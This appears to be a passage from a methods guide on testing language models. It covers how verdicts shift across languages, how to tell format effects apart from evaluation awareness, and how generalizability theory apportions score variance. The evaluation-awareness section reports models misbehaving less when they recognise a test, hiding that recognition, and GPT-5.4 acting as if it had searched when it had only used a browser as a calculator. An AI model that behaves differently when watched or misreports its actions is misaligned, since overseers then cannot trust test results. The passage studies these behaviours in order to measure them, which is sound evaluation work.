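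Individual verdicts show a different pattern. On the Reddit stories, changing the story's language reversed about as many verdicts as changing the reasoning language. On the Chinese set, changing the story's language reversed more verdicts for seven of the nine models. Reversals caused by the story's language may go in both directions and largely cancel in the average, while those caused by the reasoning language may mostly go one way. Reporting only the average shift would understate how much the story's language matters to the person who asked.

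Chance probably caused some of the reversals, but the study can't show how many, because the researchers ran each condition only once. Their measure of the average shift also ignores direction, so random variation alone would keep it above zero.

Several other things changed along with the reasoning language. The prompt said "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", which also gives the model an identity. Telling the models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long as the English reasoning, and some Chinese models often ignored the instruction to reason in English. Among models that followed the instructions well, the reasoning language had 1.6 times the effect of the story's language on the Chinese set, instead of twice. The choice of translator seems to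 matter less, since using Google Translate gave a similar ratio.

The harshness of the models' verdicts seemed to change more than which considerations mattered most to them. Li and colleagues estimated how strongly considerations such as harm, loyalty and equality predicted each model's verdicts. The order of importance stayed much the same in all four conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.88.

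Users usually can't choose the language in which a model reasons. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini didn't reason in Chinese even when told to. To estimate how a product behaves, a tester should record which language it reasons in without forcing one. Forcing the language is useful afterwards, to find out why the verdicts differ.

### The same referendum in four languages

Switzerland publishes official information on each federal referendum in German, French, Italian and Romansh, so testers don't need to translate anything. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave models the short official summaries of 48 votes held between 2021 and 2026 and told them to answer only yes or no. The table shows five of the eight models analyzed.

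| Model | Same answer in every language | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

GPT-5.4 changed its answer on one referendum and Mistral Large on 24. Mistral refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions, and the first column compares only the answers it gave. If its refusals counted as no votes, its share of yes votes in Romansh would fall from 82% to about 48%, still far above the 17% in German.

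Grok's consistency is less impressive than it looks because it almost always answered no. If it had answered yes or no at random in each language, at the rates in the table, its four answers would still have matched on about 61% of the votes. The same calculation gives about 13% for GPT-5.4. Consistency scores for yes-or-no questions should therefore be reported with the score expected by chance.

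GPT-5.4 may also have memorized the results. Its German answers matched the real outcome in 97.9% of the referendums, and Claude's matched in 95.8%. A model that has memorized which side won could give that answer in every language without having a stable position of its own. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on votes held after a model's release, but the study gives separate figures only for Llama and Command A, which had eight such votes each. A better test of GPT-5.4 would use invented proposals or referendums held after its training ended.

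Refusals also depended on the presentation. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the short German questions, so Barmettler left it out of the main analysis. It refused 54% of the short questions in Romansh, and 13% when the German version included the full official text with arguments from both sides. In French, Grok refused more often when the questions were longer, rejecting fewer than 9% of the short ones but between 50% and 73% of the longer ones. A study that drops refusals can therefore compare different sets of questions in each language.

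### Questionnaires about personality and values

Barmettler also gave models Smartvote, a questionnaire that helps Swiss voters find candidates who share their views. Models agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire, but with centre parties on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict its votes, though a moderate link could easily go undetected with only eight models. A stable political score on a questionnaire may therefore be a poor guide to concrete decisions. The mismatch between the two tests isn't a presentation effect, because they use different questions.

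In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and in English. Changing the language affected a model's profile more than repeating the questionnaire in the same language did, so random variation between runs doesn't explain all the differences. In Chinese, models generally scored higher on loyalty, authority and purity and lower on fairness and agreeableness. GPT-5.4's profile changed least.

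The models also left more questions without a valid answer in English (17.2%) than in Chinese (9.5%). For Kimi-K2, the figures were 34.1% and 6.5%. Some of these responses were refusals, and in others the model treated a question about feelings or friendships as not applicable to an AI. If the tester averages the remaining answers, the scores for the two languages come from different sets of questions. A better comparison uses only the questions answered in both languages and reports the missing answers separately.

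A model's values profile may not predict its behaviour, even if the profile stays the same in every language. Didenko and colleagues review a study of open models that compared each model's answers to a values questionnaire with how it completed descriptions of concrete situations. The median rank correlation was 0.04, practically no relation. Another study they cite found correlations below 0.3 between the values a model expressed and its behaviour in a donation task. Testers who want to know how a model advises users should therefore test its advice directly instead of relying on a questionnaire.

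### Values in real conversations

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, starts from actual use. The company sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task, drawing equally on three models and the 20 most common languages. Claude labelled which of 339 values each response expressed, such as encouragement or accuracy. A statistical method then grouped values that tended to occur together into four scales:

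- deference or caution
- warmth or rigour
- depth or brevity
- candour or execution, meaning openness about uncertainty as opposed to a polished, confident result

Responses were warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where Claude more often used humour, polite language and praise for the user's ideas. They leaned most towards rigour in English and Russian, where Claude more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Anthropic suggests that two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could get different impressions of its quality.

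The study didn't test that example directly, because the Hindi and Russian conversations came from different people with different plans, not from the same plan presented in two languages. Anthropic controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, but those controls remove only the differences that the labels capture. If more of the Hindi plans came from students and more of the Russian ones from experienced founders, Claude might have been right to encourage the first group and challenge the second.

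The labels could also depend on the language. Some languages routinely use polite forms, which a labelling model might count as warmth. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels and that Anthropic tested for language bias but couldn't fully rule it out. The four scales account for only about 15% of the variation in values that remained after the controls.

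The study's great strength is that it covers what people actually ask, which a set of invented dilemmas may not. A tester can use it to choose what to examine, then run a controlled comparison. For the business plan, the tester would translate one plan into Hindi and Russian, describe the same founder in both, and ask the model for written feedback and a decision on whether to invest. If only the tone differs, the model may be matching local manners, but if the decision also differs, the language has changed the substance of the advice.

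### A fault or a fitting adaptation

People disagree about whether a model should express the same values in every language. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) treats differences between a model's English and Chinese values as normal, and describes it as potentially concerning that most of the models' scores didn't differ significantly between the two languages. On this view, a model that expresses the same values to everyone may be imposing one culture's values on people from other cultures.

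Training a model on written principles doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Pourdavood (2026) points out in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* that particular groups of people write these principles, so the model may reflect their cultural perspective. A model could follow the principles equally well in every language and still not be culturally neutral.

Some variation is useful. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned a German crisis service when a prompt in German called for emotional support, but not when the prompt was in any of the other five languages. Someone writing in German is more likely to need that service than someone writing in Romanian.

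The case for consistency across languages is strongest when the model has information showing that the user is the same person. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* gives the example of a model that names Shakespeare when a British user asks in English and Cervantes when the same user asks in Spanish. Users may also not know that they would have received different advice in another language.

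If a model is adapting its answers to the user, they should largely stop depending on the prompt's language once the model knows who the user is. In the same study, three small, older models were told to answer as a person from a particular country. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the eight languages, averaged over eight nationalities, rose only from 0.58 to 0.62 for Gemma 2 27B and by about 0.015 for the other two models. The models evidently didn't use the stated nationality to settle on one answer across languages. Agreement was lower among languages with less training text, which suggests that weaker language skills cause part of the disagreement.

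A model can give the same answer in every language without adapting well to the user. For example, it might always give a Mexican user the typical American answer. The tester therefore has to check separately whether the answers suit the user described.

If a model adapts to the speakers of a language, its judgments in that language should also come closer to theirs. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared models' judgments with those of native speakers of six languages. The revised study covers 13 open models, including small versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. The table shows how well the models, when prompted in each language, matched the majority judgment of its native speakers. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

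| Language | Match with native speakers (weighted F1) |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Models that adapted successfully should score high in every language. The Hindi score is so low that it may not reflect moral views at all. A model that always gave the same answer would score 0.33 if the two possible answers were equally common. Some groups of speakers may also have agreed less among themselves than others, which would make their majority view harder to match.

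Farid and colleagues also examined the reasons one model, Qwen3.5-27B, gave for its judgments. Its explanations appealed mainly to consequences in five of the languages and to duty in Hindi. Across the models, choices had few consistent links with the moral values the native speakers reported. Together with the low match scores, this is good evidence that these open models weren't simply adopting local norms. The evidence is weaker for the strongest models, which the study didn't test.

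The Swiss referendums allow a similar check, because German-speaking and French-speaking regions often vote differently. When the models' answers changed between German and French, the changes didn't follow the real differences between the regions. But with 48 votes, the study had only about a 55% chance of detecting a modest correlation of 0.3, so it can't rule out that the models adapted somewhat.

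Comparing models with people can also show that models vary too little. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) asked people and models to state the moral of the same stories in several languages. Nearly all the models gave morals that were more alike across languages than people's were. The same model could therefore vary too little when interpreting stories and too much when judging a dilemma for a particular user.

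Some variation comes from how a model interprets its task. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) tested how accurately models judge values in different languages. When given only a definition, GPT-5.2 was 26 points more accurate in its best language than in its worst. Detailed criteria tended to narrow such gaps, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap fell from 16.3 to 10.6 points. If clearer instructions remove a difference, the model was probably interpreting the task differently in each language, so the difference is hard to defend as respect for local culture.

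Bilingual people are a useful comparison group, but not a standard that models should meet. Li and colleagues note that people also tend to judge moral dilemmas differently in a foreign language. A model may have learned this tendency from human writing, but a user who wants reliable advice may still prefer a model without it.

These tests can't settle how much a model's values ought to vary. Anthropic says that Claude's constitution, the document that sets out its intended values, doesn't specify this, and that the company doesn't yet know what users in different languages want. Before running a test, a tester should therefore decide, preferably with people who speak the languages, which differences would be acceptable. For example, the tester might allow a different tone and different local services, but require the same verdict when the facts and the user are the same.

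## Telling a format effect from a model that recognises a test

An exam might ask which painkiller is safest for a patient taking warfarin, a blood thinner, and list ibuprofen, aspirin, naproxen and paracetamol as options A to D. A user is more likely to type "im on warfarin and my head is killing me, got ibuprofen aspirin naproxen and paracetamol, which one". Both versions have the same options and the same answer. If a model recommends paracetamol more reliably in the exam version, the layout may have helped because the model was trained on many exam questions. Or the model may have recognised the question as a test and answered more carefully.

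*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test, which may change how it behaves. A tester needs to distinguish this from a format effect because the remedies differ. If only the layout matters, the tester can rewrite the questions the way users write them. If the model reacts to being in a test, a new layout helps only if it also hides the test, and other clues may still reveal it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that suspicion in one set of scenarios depended on how plausible the task was.

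Even on a safety test, a model can score differently across formats without recognising that it is being tested. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites a study in which models' results on safety questions differed considerably between multiple-choice and open-ended formats. The study attributed the difference to training that hadn't carried over from one format to the other. Scoring artefacts can also produce such a gap, so the tester should rule them out first.

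### How easily models recognise tests

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own test runs and its conversations with users as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts from each kind of test as tests, along with 5.38% of those from real use. Its reasoning relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. In many of the real conversations it mislabelled, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

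Larger models seem to rely less on format to recognise a test. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six open models to classify prompts and explain their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, layout and artificial-looking details made up more than 90% of the reasons they gave. Near 12 billion parameters, the share was about 60%, and most of the other reasons involved memory of particular benchmarks or reasoning about the purpose of the prompt. Changing the layout is therefore less likely to hide a test from a large model.

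Such comparisons can mislead if different models wrote the transcripts. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study of 12 models, found that conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 looked least like tests to every model that judged them. Which model wrote the conversation accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the judgements. A tester comparing test transcripts with real ones should have the same model write the responses in both.

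All these studies asked the models directly. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the question while it works on a task.

### What a probe measures

Researchers can also look for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on that activity. The researchers run the model on prompts they have already labelled as tests or real use, and record the vector at one layer, often for the last token. They then fit a formula such as:

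*P*(test) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the recorded vector, *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. If the formula classifies new prompts correctly, the vectors differ in some way between the two groups, but the probe's accuracy doesn't show what the difference is.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reported that probes in Llama 3.3 70B could separate test prompts from real ones. But if most of the test prompts are neat exam questions and most of the real ones are chatty, a probe can succeed by detecting the format.

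To separate the two, Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, crossed the purpose of a prompt with its format:

| | From a test | From real use |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark layout** | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT messages that DeepSeek-V3 rewrote as benchmark questions |
| **Casual layout** | Opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning test | ShareGPT messages as users wrote them |

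ShareGPT is a collection of conversations between users and chatbots. Devbunova trained an ordinary probe on two of the four groups, the benchmark questions and the original user messages, after matching their lengths. Devbunova also trained a second, "paired" probe on all four groups. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe, applied to the activity of Llama 3.1 8B, labelled as tests.

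| Prompts | Ordinary probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions in benchmark layout | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test dialogues in casual layout | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages in benchmark layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| User messages in casual layout | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The ordinary probe had learned to detect benchmark layout, not formal language. It labelled almost none of the user messages as tests when they were rewritten in an academic tone without that layout.

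Devbunova concludes that the paired probe had learned the purpose of the prompts. But the probe was trained and evaluated on prompts from the same four sources, so it may have learned to recognise the sources instead. Its perfect score on MuTual looks more like recognition of that dataset, because the opening line of a dialogue gives little sign of a test. The probe also labelled none of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two safety benchmarks, as tests. A stronger check would be to train the probe on some datasets and evaluate it on new ones in all four groups.

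### The same four groups in more models

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used Devbunova's prompts to test whether models could tell tests from real use. They measured how often a model gave a test prompt a higher score than a real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On ordinary chat transcripts, 24 of 37 open models beat chance, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On Devbunova's four groups, the best score was 0.622, from Gemma 3 1B, one of the smallest models. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.676 on the chat transcripts but only 0.508 on Devbunova's groups, because it labelled benchmark-style prompts as tests wherever they came from.

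These scores show that much of the apparent awareness was sensitivity to layout. They don't show that the models can't recognise a test, since even a person might not guess that a line from MuTual came from a test. Nayan and colleagues trained probes for ten Gemma models on separate prompts, then applied them to the four groups, but the probes did little better. The best layer in each model scored between 0.63 and 0.75, though picking the best of dozens of layers after seeing the results inflates the score. The average over all layers was between 0.46 and 0.60.

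The study also measured behaviour by adding a sentence of context to 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. Across 35 models, average compliance was 18.0% without the sentence, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. The drop in the grader condition is therefore not clear evidence that the models recognised a test, because both sentences may have made them more careful. A program that searched for keywords in the responses missed most of this change, putting all three figures between 17% and 18%.

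Models that were better at recognising tests in chat transcripts were less affected by these changes in context (rank correlation −0.79). A high score for recognising tests therefore does not mean that a model's behaviour will change a lot when the context does. This was the only significant correlation of the 15 between measures of awareness and its effects.

### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

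Some reasoning models write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful prompts. It refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when its reasoning described the user as testing its abilities, and 79.8% when its reasoning described the user as testing its safety. This is only a correlation. The prompts that most resemble safety tests may also be the most obviously harmful, and a model would refuse those more often anyway.

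Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested give stronger evidence. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at Apollo Research, reports that removing this awareness increased covert misbehaviour and adding it reduced covert misbehaviour. Hobbhahn also describes an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which weakening an internal feature linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more.

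But changing a model's internal activity can alter more than its awareness. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, held 5,000 neurons in QwQ-32B at their usual values for text that doesn't mention tests. The model almost stopped mentioning tests, and it also refused less. The loss of these mentions explained only 4 to 10% of the fall in refusals, while about half came from the same neurons' direct contribution to refusing. An experiment that changes such neurons could therefore weaken refusals even if awareness had no effect on refusals.

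Editing the written reasoning partly avoids this problem, but results differ between models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which such edits changed the rate of covert actions and another, by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, in which they had at most small effects on open models' answers. These studies make it likely that recognising a test changes what some models do, but they don't give testers a way to correct another model's score.

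A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In UK AI Security Institute figures cited by Donnelly and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of tests when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But the share of tests in which the model mentioned being tested unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Testers can't yet rely on probes to detect this unmentioned awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found almost no relation in six open models between a probe's score for a prompt and whether the model mentioned a test in its response.

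### Tests built from real user prompts

A developer can avoid many of the clues by testing with real conversations. Williams and colleagues took conversations that users had allowed OpenAI to use, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The model under test then wrote the next reply. GPT-5.2 took these simulated conversations for tests about as rarely as it did real ones. The two rates were within a factor of 2.6 of each other on all three of the study's measures of awareness.

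The method also predicted behaviour after release. For types of harmful content whose frequency changed by at least half, it predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But some of the predicted rates were far off. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases of this per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software.

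Outside testers can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. Tests with either dataset miss rare failures, such as one that occurs once in ten million conversations, so they can't replace deliberate attacks on safeguards. OpenAI also left out conversations with file attachments, so its results provide little evidence about photographs or documents.

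Other testers use real prompts as a baseline. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested during safety tests and during ordinary use. The rates were similar except on jailbreak tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compares test scenarios with the institute's own use of Claude Code, a programming tool. It distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. If users give the model the same odd tasks, it will be suspicious in real use too, so the test remains representative. Suspicion caused by unconvincing fake files would not occur in real use.

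### A test with four versions

Using real prompts reduces the influence of both layout and awareness, but doesn't show which one caused a gap. To find out, a tester can present the same task in two layouts, each with and without a cue about the task's purpose. In the painkiller example, the test-like version has a heading and lettered options, and the use-like version puts the same options in a casual message. The model is asked to answer in its own words in both versions, so that the same scoring method works for each.

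The cue can go in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. In one condition, the cue reads "This conversation is part of a test of AI systems." In the other, a neutral sentence of similar length replaces it, such as "This conversation appears in a window on the user's screen." Telling the model that it is in real use is a poor alternative to the neutral sentence. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models told this still gave a probability of 15 to 55% that they were in an evaluation.

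The table shows invented results for three models on 400 medicine questions. Each figure is the share of safe answers.

| | Test-like, neutral | Test-like, told it is a test | Use-like, neutral | Use-like, told it is a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 91% | 70% | 71% |
| Model B | 90% | 92% | 70% | 91% |
| Model C | 82% | 92% | 70% | 80% |

Model A's answers depend on the layout. The gap between layouts is 20 points whether both versions include the neutral sentence or both announce a test. The tester should also ask the model, in separate runs, whether each of the four versions is a test. If it answers yes far more often when the version announces a test, it detected the cue, and its answers to the problem didn't depend on that cue. If it answers yes equally often for all four versions, the cue failed and the experiment has to be repeated with a clearer one.

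Telling Model B in both versions that it is being tested shrinks the gap from 20 points to 1. This suggests that the test-like layout caused the gap mainly by revealing the test. With 400 questions per version, the margin of error on the 19-point change is about 7 points, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance.

The gap could also shrink because scores near 100% have little room to rise. Comparing odds instead of percentages accounts for this. Model B's odds of a safe answer rise from 7:3 to 9:1 with the test-like layout alone, and to 91:9 with the cue alone. If the two worked independently, together they would give odds of about 39:1, or 97.5% safe answers, which is well above the actual 92%.

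Model C responds to the layout and the cue separately. The layout adds 12 points with or without the cue, and the cue adds 10 points in either layout. If a fourth model scored the same in all four versions, neither the layout nor the cue would affect its score on these questions.

Two further versions would make the conclusion about Model B more reliable. The first adds a sentence that asks for care without mentioning a test, because Nayan and colleagues found that models also became more cautious when told that a situation was real. If this sentence has the same effect, the model may be reacting to the request for care. The second adds "This is not an evaluation" to the test-like version. If the layout raised the score by revealing the test, the score should now fall from 90% towards 70%. Donnelly and colleagues trained a Qwen model to mark its answers whenever it recognised a test. This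 kind of statement cut the share of marked answers on MMLU from 99.7% to 0.1%, while saying that the model was deployed cut it only to 98.3%. A model without this training may not take the statement so literally.

Testers should repeat the four versions in each language the claim covers. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) notes that the earlier studies it reviews used only English. A stiff translation could make a question look more like a test, and the tester could then mistake the effect of the model recognising a test for an effect of language.

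For all three invented models, 70% is the best estimate of how they would do in ordinary use. With Model A, the tester can rely on that estimate once the layout of the questions matches that of real messages. With Models B and C, the tester also has to check that the model can't recognise the questions resembling ordinary use as tests, by mixing them with real messages and asking the model to pick out the tests.

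## Estimating how much a score depends on presentation

A model tested with only one wording might have scored several points higher or lower with another equally good wording. The usual margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty, because it reflects only the number of questions. To include it, the tester has to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from presentation and how much comes from other sources.

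### Dividing the variation among its sources

Educational researchers faced the same problem with exams. A student's essay mark depends not only on the essay's quality but also on the topic and the examiner. *Generalizability theory* estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from each of these sources. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). Later standard texts include Shavelson and Webb's primer, *Generalizability Theory* (1991), and Brennan's book of the same title (2001).

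The theory calls each source of variation a *facet*, and the size of its contribution is called a *variance component*. A tester first runs a small pilot, the *G-study*, to estimate the components. The tester then uses them in a *D-study* to predict how precise a larger test would be with different numbers of questions, presentations or runs.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, November 2026), a tutorial, applies this to language models that grade texts. It simulates three models grading 120 requests written by learners of English, using four wordings of the instructions and five runs of each. Repeat runs with the same model and wording agree closely (a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93, where 1 is perfect). But if other models and wordings would have been equally acceptable, only 74% of the variation in a single run's scores reflects differences between the texts. Running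 the same model and wording five times raises this to 78%, while four runs spread over two models and two wordings raise it to 88%. Because the data are simulated, these figures illustrate the method and aren't evidence about real models.

### The error of an average score

For a test of one model, each result can be written as a sum:

result = overall average + effect of the presentation + effect of the question + remainder

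The three effects have these variance components:

- **σ²ₚ, presentation:** how much presentations differ in average difficulty
- **σ²_q, question:** how much questions differ in difficulty
- **σ²ᵣ, remainder:** questions that are hard only in certain presentations, plus chance variation between runs

If the tester asks the same *n*_q questions in each of *n*ₚ presentations, the variance of the average score is:

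σ²ₚ/*n*ₚ + σ²_q/*n*_q + σ²ᵣ/(*n*ₚ*n*_q)

The standard error is the square root of this sum. If each presentation has its own set of *n*_q questions, the middle term becomes σ²_q/(*n*ₚ*n*_q), because the test covers more questions.

Suppose the components are 0.0025 for presentation, 0.12 for questions and 0.08 for the remainder, with each answer scored 0 or 1. The presentations then have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 1,000 calls to the model, the tester could choose among these designs:

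| Design | Presentation term | Question term | Remainder term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One presentation, 1,000 questions | 0.00250 | 0.00012 | 0.00008 | 5.2 points |
| Ten presentations, 100 different questions each | 0.00025 | 0.00012 | 0.00008 | 2.1 points |
| Ten presentations of the same 100 questions | 0.00025 | 0.00120 | 0.00008 | 3.9 points |

Adding questions to the first design doesn't reduce the presentation term, because that term doesn't contain *n*_q. Anand (2026) makes the same argument about judge models in *Ask Which, Not How Good*. If a test uses one judge, adding questions doesn't remove the error from that judge favouring some systems over others.

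The usual formula would give the first design a standard error of 1.4 points, because it counts only the variation between answers within one presentation. A 95% interval based on it would contain the true average over presentations about 41% of the time. With 10,000 questions, the interval would be narrower but still centred on the score for that one wording, so it would contain the true average only about 14% of the time. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found this pattern in real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of responses. With one judge model and one wording of its instructions, the coverage of nominal 95% intervals was reasonable at 100 comparisons but only 78% at 2,000.

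If new wordings took no effort to produce, the tester could use a different one for every question, which would lower the standard error to about 1.4 points. The tester would then have a precise average score but couldn't tell which wordings lower it.

### How large the presentation component is

Studies of wording have often found a much smaller presentation component than the one in this example. Messing tested three models on 200 MMLU questions with four wordings. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across wordings. Differences in question difficulty accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average score, and all the terms involving wording together accounted for 2.7%.

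That share depends on the test's design, because Messing's figure is for an average over four wordings. With one wording, the wording terms would be four times as large and would make up about 10% of the total. The share would also rise if the test had more questions, because the question terms would shrink.

Messing's range suggests a standard deviation between wordings of about 0.7 points. If the invented example used that figure instead of 5 points, the standard error would be 1.6 points for one presentation with 1,000 questions and 3.6 points for ten presentations of the same 100 questions. The tester would then get a more precise average by using the budget for more questions instead of more presentations.

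Messing left out a fifth wording because it didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off as a result. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the share due to wording from 2.7% to 70%. One faulty version can therefore make a model look very sensitive to presentation.

Messing also varied the wording of the instructions given to judge models on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, while keeping the tested models' responses fixed. The wording component was less than 0.5% of the variance, while terms involving the choice of judge model made up 73%. This is a reason to use several judges, but it doesn't show that safeguards hold up when a user rewords a harmful request.

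Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, also found that the prompt mattered little. They had 16 models rate transcripts of school mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils learned. The choice of model and prompting strategy together reliably accounted for only 15% of the error. However, pupils' progress is hard to predict from a transcript, so the other sources of error were large, and 15% of the total can still be a substantial amount.

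Romanou and colleagues attribute roughly half of the variance in most open models' results to changes in the prompt, and more than a quarter in the commercial models' results. This seems to contradict the findings above, but they measured how much the correctness of individual answers varies, whereas Messing's 2.7% concerns the error of an average. In the invented example, presentation would account for 41% of the variance on their measure, or (0.0025 + 0.08)/0.2025. If the standard deviation between presentations were 0.7 points instead of 5, it would still account for 40%. The average score can therefore be very stable even when this measure is high.

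Their figures are also upper limits, because they include chance variation between runs, and they cover typing errors and stray characters as well as rewordings.

The average over a whole benchmark can also be steadier than the averages over its parts. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 prompt templates. Overall scores changed little, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within single subjects, though, scores with the best and worst templates typically differed by about 10 points.

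Much of that gap could arise even if all templates were equally good for a subject as a whole. MMLU has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, or roughly 250 per subject. If the remainder component were 0.08, as in the invented example, the best and worst of 100 equally good templates would differ by about 9 points on 250 questions, but by about 1 point on the whole benchmark.

### Running a pilot

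The same problem affects a pilot. Suppose a tester tries ten presentations on the same 100 questions, and no presentation is harder than another on average. With a remainder of 0.08, the ten scores would still have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and the best and worst would differ by about 9 points. The raw spread therefore overstates the presentation component. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) instead recommends a mixed model, a statistical method that estimates all the components together and gives less weight to averages based on few answers.

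Testing only a few presentations also makes the estimate imprecise. Kishore's estimate of the wording component, based on four wordings, is 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996, so the true value could be almost 19 times the estimate. Messing's MMLU result calls for similar caution because it also comes from four wordings. Kishore recommends using six to ten paraphrases and having two experts check that they are equivalent before any data is collected. The test would underestimate sensitivity to wording if the paraphrases were nearly identical, and overestimate it if they changed the task.

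Messing found that repeating identical calls made an average only slightly more precise. For AILuminate, moving from one judge and one wording of the judge's instructions to three of each would cut the standard error by 49%, with nine times as many calls. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5% or so, with 120 times as many calls as the original design. The pilot still needs some repeats to distinguish random variation from questions that are hard only in certain presentations.

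### When an average is the wrong summary

The formula treats the presentations as a sample from a larger set. This makes sense for paraphrases, because the ten that the tester wrote stand for the many other ways users might phrase the same question.

Text, image and speech are fixed conditions, not a sample in this sense, and the tester usually wants to know the score for each one. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) makes this distinction for a Chinese exam. It treats the individual tasks and raters as samples because others could have been used. The two types of task, telling a story and answering an email, are treated as fixed because every version of the exam includes both.

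Suppose the tax assistant from the earlier example answers 90% of typed English questions correctly, 88% of photographed ones and 60% of Swahili voice messages. The plain average is 79%, which doesn't match the accuracy for any of the three groups. Weighting the scores by their assumed shares of requests (60%, 25% and 15%) gives 85%, a fair estimate of how many requests the product handles correctly. But neither average shows how poorly it serves people who use voice. The tester should report all three scores, each averaged over several paraphrases, and add the weighted figure only if someone needs it.

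A tester can treat languages either way. If a company promises support for Swahili and Hausa, each needs its own score. If the claim is about low-resource languages in general, the tester can draw a random sample of them and estimate how much scores vary across them.

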